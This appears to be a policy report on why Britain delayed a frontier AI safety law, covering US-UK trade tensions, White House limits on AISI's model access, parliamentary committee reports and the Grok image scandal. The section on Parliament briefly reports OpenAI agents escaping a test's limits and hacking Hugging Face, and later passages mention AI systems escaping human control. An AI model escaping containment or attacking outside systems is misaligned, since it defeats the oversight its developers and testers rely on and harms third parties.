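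Burnham and Trump disagreed publicly about regulation. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham said governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI. He planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek global rules, but Trump rejected the idea (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). A global agreement would bind American companies only if Washington joined it, whereas a British law would not need Trump's consent and would be a more direct challenge to Washington.

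The meeting did not settle the older disputes. On 27 October Kirkwood wrote that the deal had "tentatively returned to the negotiating table" but that talks on tax and online safety were still stalled. Kirkwood saw signs that Burnham might make concessions to avoid further tariffs. Neither government had announced a settlement by early December.

### The White House and AISI's access to models

Two days after the leaders met, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

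An unnamed senior American official gave two reasons for the request. The first was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the request came amid growing concern about the cybersecurity risks of powerful models. The official's second reason, given to Politico, was that the United States should go first "because they're American companies".

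Anthropic appears to have complied. It had made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a group of American organisations. It did not give the model to AISI, and said it was working with the US government to expand access. AISI's arrangements were voluntary, so they gave Britain no legal way to object.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites the newspaper's account that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the reversal. Butcher calls the original decision an order, while Politico had called it a request. The difference may have been small in practice, since American AI companies have strong reasons to keep the White House happy.

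Trump's remarks suggest that the disagreement was about more than security. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that he had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. But no published account links the request to the Digital Services Tax or the trade talks, and the White House withdrew the request within about three weeks even though those disputes continued.

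Washington had already shown that it could cut Britain off from frontier models. Earlier in 2026 it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Starmer's government asked for an exemption in June and was told there was "zero chance".

These episodes suggest that a minister considering a frontier AI law has to plan for American retaliation that could include lost access to AI as well as tariffs. Suppose Britain had already required developers to submit models for pre-release testing, and the White House had then told Anthropic to withhold one. Anthropic could have delayed its British launch, broken British law or defied its own government. Delay would probably have been the safest choice, and British companies would have had to wait for the model.

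### Did any American demand concern frontier AI law?

The table covers the complaints and requests that news organisations reported between December 2025 and October 2026.

| American complaint or request | Who made it | Britain's known response | Did it concern frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or end the Digital Services Tax | The administration publicly, and unnamed officials | Refused in 2025; willing to talk in 2026 | No |
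| Weaken online safety rules | Unnamed officials and diplomats | Said they were not negotiable | Not directly, although Britain was extending them to some AI services |
| Accept American food standards | Unnamed officials | Allowed more beef, but said its standards had not changed | No |
| Ease rules on industrial goods | Unnamed officials | None reported | No |
| Reconsider the under-16s ban and the plan for broadcasters | Diplomats at a private meeting | None reported | No |
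| Withhold new models from AISI until the US has tested them | The White House, to American companies | Lobbied successfully for a reversal | Yes, but it concerned voluntary testing |

None of these was a demand that Britain abandon or weaken the frontier AI bill. The pressure on AISI came closest, but Washington directed it at companies and did not ask Parliament to do anything.

Washington may still have cared about the bill. British ministers had not published one, so American officials had no text to criticise. The trade talks were private and covered "digital and technology" policy, so a negotiator could have raised AI law without it leaking. British ministers could also guess how Washington would treat a law on OpenAI and Google from how it treated the tax and the Online Safety Act. The bill's delay began in spring 2025, before the suspension, but the suspension might have prolonged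 it.

### Trade barriers or Britain's own business?

American critics of Britain's digital rules call them trade barriers in disguise. Americans for Tax Reform's *US-UK Trade Deal Disappoints* criticizes the May 2025 trade deal for doing nothing about the Digital Services Tax or the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, a 2024 law that gives Britain's competition regulator more power over the largest technology companies. It calls such measures "anti-American" and a threat to jobs and investment. On this view, Britain could not fairly ask for lower tariffs on its cars while taxing and regulating America's most successful exporters.

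The group supports its case with an industry estimate that EU digital rules cost large American companies over $2.2 billion a year in compliance, and could cost more than $20 billion with fines and legal risks. The EU's rules are broader than Britain's, so these figures are of little use for estimating costs in Britain.

The better American argument is that Britain's tax, though it does not mention nationality, has revenue thresholds that exclude most British companies and include several very large American ones. British ministers can reply that a tax on very large companies is bound to fall on American ones because most very large companies are American. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a measure by its wording or its effects.

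A frontier AI law would face the same argument, since it would apply mainly to American companies. Ministers could defend the law by basing its thresholds on what a model can do, so that a Chinese or British developer with an equally powerful model would have the same duties. An American official who judged laws by their effects might still call it discriminatory.

That accusation would be harder to defend if the United States had similar rules. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The article describes this as a possible shift in Trump's long-standing opposition to binding safety requirements. A British duty to report incidents could now resemble American policy, though compulsory testing by a foreign government would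 still go further.

Britain's main argument is that elected governments should set their own taxes and safety rules. The campaigners who wrote to Burnham said British lawmakers should set British tax policy, and not at Trump's "behest". Ministers said much the same in December 2025 when they refused to negotiate away digital regulation. Their record is mostly consistent with this, since the tax and the Online Safety Act both survived. But earlier talks about cutting the tax, and the offer to discuss it in August 2026, gave Washington some reason to think more pressure might work.

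### How trade terms could limit model testing

A trade agreement could restrict a frontier AI law without mentioning such laws. The main concern is clauses that stop governments from demanding source code, the instructions programmers write to make software work.

The usual clause bars each country from requiring access to source code owned by the other's companies as a condition of selling or using the software there. Companies want it because a government could pass their secrets to a local competitor. Project DisCo, an American technology industry blog, argues that a digital agreement between the United States and Britain should support both countries' AI plans, and lists source code and algorithm protection among the industry's needs. It also suggests that an agreement would attract investment that might otherwise avoid Britain.

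*AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), a brief from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, argues that regulators need access to source code for some audits and checks of AI systems. If a trade agreement bars them from requiring that access, they may have to rely on what the developer chooses to show them.

These clauses usually contain exceptions. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects algorithms as well as source code, but it lets regulators and courts demand either for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action if they keep it confidential. Trade agreements also commonly have a general exception for national security.

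A law on pre-release testing might require developers to submit every new frontier model to a regulator. A developer could argue that this was a standing condition of sale, not a "specific" investigation. The government would reply that each test examined a particular model. The outcome would depend on the exact wording and on what the regulator asked to see.

| What the regulator might require | Would a typical source-code clause prevent it? |
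|---|---|
| Answers to test questions, through the interface customers use | Probably not, since the code stays with the developer |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | Probably not |
| A version of the model without its safeguards, run on the developer's computers | Probably not |
| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Unclear, because programmers do not write weights as they write source code |
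| The code used to train the model or run its safeguards | Yes, unless an exception applied |

The law Labour described before the 2024 election mainly concerned test results and safety data, so a source-code clause would probably leave most of it intact. The clause would matter more if Britain later wanted to inspect how developers trained their models or read the code for their safeguards.

Britain has already accepted source-code clauses in some of its trade agreements. A similar clause in an agreement with the United States would have a much greater effect, because American companies develop most frontier models. It would restrict Parliament only if the agreement were binding, which the Technology Prosperity Deal is not. The United States is not known to have proposed such a clause in its talks with Britain.

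The Oxford brief recommends removing source-code clauses from trade agreements or rewriting them to protect trade secrets while leaving regulators the access they need. For a frontier AI law, British negotiators could ask for an exception that expressly covers routine pre-release testing. They would have to ask before signing, when Parliament might not yet have decided what AISI should be allowed to inspect.

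## What happened to the frontier AI bill, and the reasons ministers gave

In January 2025 ministers promised to consult on the frontier AI bill that spring. They postponed it twice before Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal. By December 2026 the business secretary was arguing publicly against such a law, and ministers had changed their explanation at almost every stage.

| Date | What happened | Explanation at the time |
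|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill | They wanted to align with the Trump administration |
| June 2025 | The Guardian reported a second, longer delay | They wanted a wider bill that also covered copyright |
| 18 September 2025 | Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal | |
| 17 November 2025 | A minister declined to give a date for the bill | The government does not speculate about future sessions of Parliament |
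| 20 May 2026 | A minister, asked for enforceable rules, pointed to existing ones | Existing law, new powers over chatbots and AISI's work |
| Starmer's last months | A plan for compulsory pre-release testing lapsed | The Guardian reported this only in September 2026 |
| October 2026 | Narayan refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" | Britain lacked the infrastructure for superintelligence, and copyright law already prevented it |
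| 30 November 2026 | Burnham called for global guardrails | Countries had to act together |
| 6 December 2026 | Reynolds rejected compulsory testing | Britain might lose access to frontier models |

### Two delays before the deal

Labour first planned a short bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had hoped to publish it before Christmas 2024, and that it would have made companies hand over their largest models for AISI to test. Labour sources told the newspaper that the bill would not appear before the summer. Ministers wanted to align their policy with Trump's and were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

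The second reason is the most direct evidence that the wish for investment held back the bill. But it comes from unnamed people who mentioned Washington and the companies together, so it is hard to tell which worried ministers more.

It does help to explain a change of mind that otherwise looks odd. On 13 January 2025 ministers said the bill would give businesses certainty and help growth. Trump took office a week later, and in February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, where Vance attacked excessive regulation. Ministers said they had their own objections to the text, but they were already moving closer to the American position.

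In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the bill would take at least another year. Kyle now wanted a much broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the session of Parliament expected to begin in 2026. Members of the House of Lords had spent months trying to amend a separate data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used for training. The government hoped to settle that argument in the AI bill instead.

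Adding copyright to the bill made it much harder to pass. The original version covered a handful of developers that had already agreed to most of what it required. Copyright also affects newspapers, record labels and novelists, who disagree with the AI companies about almost everything. A copyright dispute could now delay the testing of models for dangerous capabilities.

Both delays came before the deal, but Britain was already seeking American investment, and the hope of attracting it could have influenced ministers.

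### From the deal to the end of Starmer's government

The promised consultation had not appeared two months after the signing. On 17 November 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, asked when the government would publish the consultation and when it would introduce a bill (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). The minister replied, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025), and promised to keep Parliament informed.

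Ministers often answer this way before a King's Speech, so the reply does not prove that they had made a new decision. It is a less convincing excuse for not publishing the consultation, which needed no time in Parliament. The government could have published it at any point without setting a date for the bill.

In a debate on AI safety on 10 December, Narayan, then a junior minister, told MPs that "our prosperity will be led by science, technology and AI" and described the new AI Growth Zones in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east (Parallel Parliament, *AI safety*, 2025). He was partly answering an MP's question about growth, but his remarks still show how closely ministers by then connected AI policy with investment, even in a debate about the dangers of AI. News broke within a week that Washington had suspended the deal.

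Narayan did not accept that safety and growth were opposed. After an AI summit in India, he told a parliamentary committee that Britain would benefit from AI "only if people adopt it with trust", according to UK Parliament. Ministers had made much the same argument for the frontier AI bill in January 2025.

Kyle had postponed the bill to the 2026–27 session, so the King's Speech that opened that session was the obvious time to revive it. The government did not introduce a bill. On 20 May 2026 an MP asked what ministers would do to replace voluntary commitments with enforceable standards. In an answer published by Westminster Brief, the minister said that regulations already applied to AI "at the point of use", that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers over chatbots, and that AISI was a world leader.

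Labour had promised to put duties on developers, whereas rules at the point of use apply to organisations that use their models. A bank that uses a model to assess loans, for instance, may have no way of finding out how the developer tested it.

On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers had been working on a plan to make pre-release testing compulsory, but that it had lapsed in Starmer's last months in office. This weakens the case that the deal killed the bill, because the bill's central requirement was apparently still under discussion well after Britain had signed.

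The plan may have run out of political support. Starmer's own party was losing confidence in him, so he had little authority to start a fight with the world's largest technology companies. There was also a problem with Washington, because in June the Trump administration refused his request for access to Anthropic's latest models. That would have made it difficult to announce that month that Anthropic had to submit those models to a British regulator.

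### Parliament asks for a law

Burnham faced demands for legislation within weeks of taking office. In July OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether developers had to report such incidents.

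Four days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use in Britain of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to Burnham in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and also wanted Burnham to pursue an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach. Backbench bills of this type rarely become law without the government's help.

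Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published its report on AI on 14 September after a year-long inquiry that took more than 70 written submissions. The committee complained that the government had concentrated on the benefits of AI for growth, and quoted one witness who said that "the only growth worth having is one that protects human rights". It gave ministers credit for reducing some risks to national security.

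In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a far wider law than Labour had promised. Companies would have duties at every stage, from designing a model to using it, with heavier duties where the risks were greater. The law would ban some uses, perhaps including subliminal techniques and certain kinds of profiling, and other high-risk systems would need approval in advance. The committee also proposed a single independent regulator that could write codes of practice and punish companies for breaking them.

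Ministers did not rule out legislation at this stage. "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient," a spokesperson said, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan the same day. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having sent his cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before, and said he had written an article for the Times.

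Byrne's committee opened its own inquiry in October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that led them to leave, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to their evidence, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

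The first report from that inquiry, *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, came out on 18 November. In it, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Half of them concern information:

- AISI has no legal right of access to models.
- Nobody independent has to verify a developer's claims about safety.
- Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
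- They need not report serious incidents.
- Employees who speak out have too little protection.

Four more gaps concern control. The government has not defined which risks are unacceptable, and it cannot halt the release of a dangerous model. Developers face too few limits on how they train and use models internally before release. There are also too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The tenth gap is that people harmed by AI may struggle to get compensation.

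Closing most of these gaps would require legal powers to demand a model or stop its release, so more effort or staff at AISI would not be enough. The committee valued developers' voluntary co-operation and wanted to protect it, but pointed out that co-operation does not guarantee early access to models, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee thought Britain might need five approaches at once: targeted laws on known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Burnham's government has focused on the international convention.

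The three proposals also cover different things. Sobel's bill deals with a technology that does not yet exist, the human rights committee's proposal covers AI in workplaces and prisons as well as in laboratories, and the business committee's applies mainly to frontier developers. A minister willing to legislate would first have to decide which law Parliament wanted. The short bill that Labour had planned in 2024 would not fully meet any of the three proposals.

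### "A bill for the sake of doing a bill"

Narayan gave his fullest explanation at Labour's party conference. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the power supplies and data centres to build it and because copyright law stood in the way. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reported on 8 October.

He was talking about superintelligence, so his refusal did not formally cover the frontier AI bill. But his reasoning would apply to any law limited to models developed in Britain, since very few are. It would not apply to a law on models sold in Britain, because an American model can help a criminal attack a British hospital wherever it was trained.

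Narayan also overstated English copyright law by saying it was "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in Britain, as John Buyers of the law firm CMS pointed out in reply. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, though licences for enough text are expensive and hard to obtain. Training without permission can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the copyright owner.

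The main British court case shows how easily developers can avoid even that. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, for copying its photographs. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence the training had happened in Britain, and it dropped its claim about the training.

Ministers had now used copyright to explain the absence of a bill in two incompatible ways. In June 2025 they said the bill had to wait until they had settled the law on copyright. In October 2026 they said that law was so strict that Britain did not need a bill on superintelligence.

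### Burnham puts international agreement first

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. In a statement that day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails". Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

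Burnham wants countries to agree to these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's help to other countries.

The second and third guardrails resemble the old frontier AI bill quite closely. In the statement, however, Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. He promised to pass a cyber security bill but did not mention a frontier AI bill.

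An international agreement has an advantage over a British law. If Britain alone required testing, a developer could launch its model everywhere else first, but it would gain nothing by avoiding Britain if all the large markets required the same tests. Developers would also have one set of rules to follow, and governments could recognise each other's test results.

The disadvantage of this approach is delay. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the Manchester summit will not take place until November 2027, nearly three and a half years after Labour's manifesto. Trump has already rejected the idea of global rules, and the G20 cannot impose them on a member that refuses. If Burnham waits for US agreement, he may have to wait at least until the country has another president. Such a delay fits badly with his warning that the world is approaching a "dangerous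 tipping point".

According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Burnham has kept open the possibility of introducing domestic protections before the international talks finish. He has not said what would persuade him to do so.

### Reynolds and the fear of losing access

The case for a law received unexpected support on 5 December from Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6. In a speech in Doha, Metreweli said developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. By the speech's figures, worldwide spending on AI was more than £2 trillion a year, over 25,000 times the £80 million that AISI had.

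Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC the next morning that it would be counterproductive if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he opposed making independent testing a legal duty. Metreweli had called for testing to become normal practice. Companies could in principle accept that without a British law, so the two did not flatly contradict each other.

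Reynolds also argued that frontier AI was "not something any one country could pass a law for", because companies build the best models in the United States and then, after a delay, in China. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that people wanted "emotionally satisfying" steps. He preferred to prepare for the risks, work with other countries and build up British AI companies. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

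Britain could lose access in three ways. A developer might decide that British testing was too slow or expensive and launch its model there late or not at all. The US government might order the developer to withhold the model. Or the developer might keep selling to British customers but tell AISI less than before.

The first has some precedent. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the European Union, and Apple delayed its AI features there, and both blamed EU rules. Those rules concerned data protection and competition, however, and frontier developers did not abandon the EU when its AI Act took effect. The AI Act does not require a government body to test every model before release, so it is an imperfect guide to how developers would respond to a British law with that requirement.

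The second has already happened without any British law. The US government kept Anthropic's latest models from foreigners earlier in 2026, and in September it asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. A British law might still give the White House another reason to restrict access, and ministers had just spent weeks persuading it to change its mind.

The third worries officials most directly. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that they feared a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American tools. Developers show AISI unfinished models partly because it cannot punish them. If its findings could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers might insist that it hand over only what the law required. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

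Parliament could reduce this problem by creating a separate regulator and leaving AISI as a research body. British aviation works somewhat like this, with one organisation investigating accidents to learn from them and another enforcing the rules. But developers might still suspect that anything they showed AISI would reach the regulator.

### How losing access differs from losing investment

Reynolds's argument was about access, and he did not say that a law would drive away data centres. His argument is stronger than the investment argument in one respect, because a duty to test models offered in Britain gives a developer a reason to delay selling them there but little reason to move a data centre.

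| | Losing investment | Losing access |
|---|---|---|
| What Britain would lose | Data centres, construction work and some permanent jobs | The use of the newest models by businesses, public services and AISI |
| Who could take it away | Developers, data centre companies and property investors | Developers and the US government |
| Who would suffer | Mainly the areas that expected a project | Users across the economy |
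| What the company would give up | A site it could probably replace abroad | Its revenue from British customers |

The economic stakes are probably larger too. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the possible gain from AI at up to £38 billion of output a year. If all of that gain depended on the newest models and a law delayed every one of them by a month, the economy would run a month behind and output would be about £3 billion a year lower. The actual cost of such a delay would be much smaller, because most organisations have hardly begun to use the models they already have, though losing access for years would be more serious.

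Regulation could also weaken security. Reynolds argued that if criminals use the latest models to find weaknesses in British computer systems, the people defending those systems need models that are just as good. This is the hardest part of his case to answer, because attackers abroad could still use a model that a British law had kept from defenders.

American data centres in Britain do not guarantee British access to the models they run, because the £31 billion of pledges included no right to use them. A developer can run its model in Northumberland for customers elsewhere and refuse to sell it to anyone in Britain, and the US government can order it to refuse.

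The two fears overlap, because the same few companies could withdraw both their models and their money. A minister may also find access easier to talk about, since warning that a safety law might deprive Britain of its cyber defences sounds responsible rather than weak, as a warning about upsetting Microsoft would. Reynolds may have sincerely believed the access argument, but the fact that he used it on television does not show that investment had stopped mattering.

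### Can Parliament set the terms?

Liam Byrne answered Reynolds by saying that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as Constantin reported. Britain already does this with other imports. It has no power over a car factory in Japan, but the manufacturer must meet British safety standards to sell its cars in Britain.

Byrne and Reynolds were partly talking about different laws. Britain cannot slow down AI research in California, and Byrne's own committee accepted that most frontier developers are outside British jurisdiction. But Britain could make testing a condition of sale in Britain without controlling what happens in California. Reynolds's remark about one country acting alone is therefore a good argument against a British law to slow the race, but a weaker one against a law on testing.

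His better objection is that the developers might decide not to sell in Britain. A carmaker that leaves Britain has rivals eager to replace it, but only a few companies make frontier models, nearly all of them in the United States or China, so British customers could not easily switch if the American developers withdrew.

But a developer that refused to sell in Britain, a £3 trillion economy, would lose its customers there to any rival willing to accept the test. The threat would be credible only if the test were very burdensome, if the developers acted together, or if the US government told them to refuse. Parliament could also make the test less burdensome, for example by setting a short deadline for the regulator or accepting results from an American regulator.

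Conditions of sale would not cover every model. Anyone in Britain can download an open-weight model from a Chinese developer that has no office or sales there. In practice, the regulator could not fine the developer or recall the copies. A law would still cover the models most British organisations pay for through subscriptions and cloud services.

### Which explanation fits the record?

The wish to align with Washington is the best explanation for the first delay. The Guardian's sources gave it as a reason at the time, and ministers had been promoting the bill until the change, which came within weeks of Trump's inauguration. It also explains why ministers did not rush to legislate during the trade talks. It cannot be the whole explanation, because officials apparently kept planning compulsory testing into 2026.

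The American reason for waiting had weakened by December 2026. The newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the US government block dangerous models, and one would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. British ministers could no longer assume that pre-release testing was an idea found only outside the United States. If Congress passed such a law, Britain could copy its tests, which would make it harder for developers to complain about a second set. Ministers might equally wait to see which proposal passed.

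Fear of losing access to American models could explain the government's handling of the bill in the last few months, when Washington had twice shown that it could cut Britain off. It is a poor explanation for 2025, because Britain already relied on those models then, yet nobody is known to have given this fear as a reason for either of the first two delays.

The copyright dispute at least partly explains the second delay. Once ministers saw how long it would last, they could have separated the two subjects again and passed a short safety bill. They chose not to, which suggests either that they no longer thought the bill was urgent or that the dispute gave them a convenient reason to put it off.

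Changes of minister probably delayed the bill. Kyle left DSIT in September 2025, Kendall ran it for ten months, and Burnham then abolished the department. But Narayan worked on AI throughout that period, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights took this continuity as a reason to think its evidence was still relevant. Reynolds, too, had been in the cabinet when the government promised the bill. The changes do not explain why ministers who had served under Starmer started arguing against a bill.

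The belief that no country can regulate frontier AI alone has a similar weakness. The facts Reynolds relied on were not new. American companies already built most of the leading models in 2024, and Labour promised binding rules on them anyway. Ministers may since have come to see more danger in annoying those companies, or the American government behind them.

The remaining possible explanation for the delay is investment. The Guardian's report of February 2025 is evidence that ministers were already worried about Britain's appeal to AI companies before there was a deal. Nothing in the later record shows that the September pledges made them more cautious, and no minister is known to have cited Microsoft's £22 billion, or any other pledge, as a reason to delay. Ministers also kept the testing plan for several months after the deal was signed, though nobody outside government knows how seriously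 they took it.

Lobbying could also have mattered. In her September letter, Onwurah criticised Matt Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public research agency, calling it "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford had written the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which recommended that the government clarify its frontier rules quickly. The appointment came too late to explain the delays of 2025, and Onwurah did not suggest it had affected the bill.

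The deal therefore seems to have confirmed a decision ministers had largely made by June 2025, that a frontier AI law could wait. It also gave them more to lose by changing their minds. Its suspension in December 2025 may have had a greater effect than its signing, because from then on ministers were trying to win back what Washington had taken away.

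## Rules Britain has imposed or sought on American AI firms since the deal

Britain kept regulating American technology companies after September 2025, which suggests that ministers did not fear every rule that might upset them. Ofcom investigated X, and the competition regulator placed Google and Apple under special supervision. Ministers took powers over chatbots, sought more over AI developers, and withheld a copyright exception that the developers wanted. The frontier AI bill was still pending during this period.

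### Grok and the rules for chatbots

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to "undress" people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

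Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. X first limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers. Starmer's office said this had merely made unlawful images "a premium service". On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, brought forward a new criminal offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent, and promised to ban tools designed to make such images.

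The American reaction was mixed. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship, and Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, said "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X. But David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, met Vice President JD Vance and reported that Vance also found the images Grok had produced unacceptable.

The scandal also exposed a gap in the law. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services and pornography sites. Ofcom could investigate X because its users share posts. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does not search the web may fit none of these categories. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the separate Grok app over its creation of the images.

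Later that month Starmer promised to make every chatbot provider follow the Act's rules on illegal content, which require a company to assess whether its service could expose people to illegal material and take steps to prevent it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers over chatbots.

X is a poor test of whether investment protects a company from regulation. Neither X nor xAI had made any of the main pledges of September 2025, so Ofcom could punish X without putting a data centre at risk. The plan to cover all chatbots is better evidence, because it would affect OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and Starmer announced it while Washington was already complaining about Britain's online safety rules. But these companies could not easily campaign against rules to stop chatbots generating images of child abuse, so ministers risked less opposition than they might have over a law on testing.

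### AI in the cyber security bill

Two months after signing the deal, Starmer's government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as energy, water and health care from cyberattacks. The bill would also impose security duties on companies that manage other organisations' computer systems and on large data centres, which ministers were asking American companies to build. A company could be fined up to £17 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for the most serious breaches of these duties.

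At first it was unclear how far the bill covered AI. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an August proposal by Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on children's safety online, to add "an AI product or service" to the digital services in the bill. Peers often propose such amendments to make a minister explain what a bill means. Kidron wanted to know whether the bill covered large language models and chatbots.

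Other peers went further. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported in September that they had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The other half of the problem, according to the article, was that British firms relied too much on foreign technology. If the government switched off an American model, a hospital that depended on it would lose it too.

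On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring something similar, namely powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. That work was separate from their changes to the bill, which would require providers to report more cyber incidents.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked the bill to frontier AI on 12 October in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). He said the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology. He wanted the bill to better protect essential services from AI cyberattacks and from AI systems that escape human control. For instance, companies might have to report near misses so that others could learn from them.

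The government proposed its amendment on 19 October, eight days after the Telegraph reported that the White House had stopped asking developers to withhold models from AISI. Narayan had just confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers included AI in the bill despite any concern they may have had about losing that access again.

#### What the clause would allow

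Accounts of the clause differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest purpose, to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation (rules they make under powers an Act gives them) and would consult the industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought the clause went much further, giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models. On this reading, the government could also impose sanctions on companies that refused.

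Both accounts could be accurate, because the government was explaining why it wanted the power, while Smith was describing how a minister might use it. A future government could use the clause more aggressively without a new Act.

Foreign developers could come under the bill as "critical suppliers", companies on which an essential service depends. If a water company used an assistant built on an OpenAI model to help run its pumps, OpenAI might have no duty to British regulators under the existing rules, which apply at the point of use. If the government could treat OpenAI as a critical supplier, it could ask the developer directly how the model worked and what had gone wrong.

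Smith argues that this could apply even to the developer of an open-weight model. That would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that had put its model online and had no contract with the water company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are easier to reach because they have offices in London.

#### Scrutiny and access to models

Smith complained that the government had added the clause so late that Monday 26 October would probably be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. The Commons must also approve changes made in the Lords, but MPs usually spend little time on them. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when Burnham again promised to pass it.

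The article's other main objection was that regulation could delay British access to new models. It cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union.

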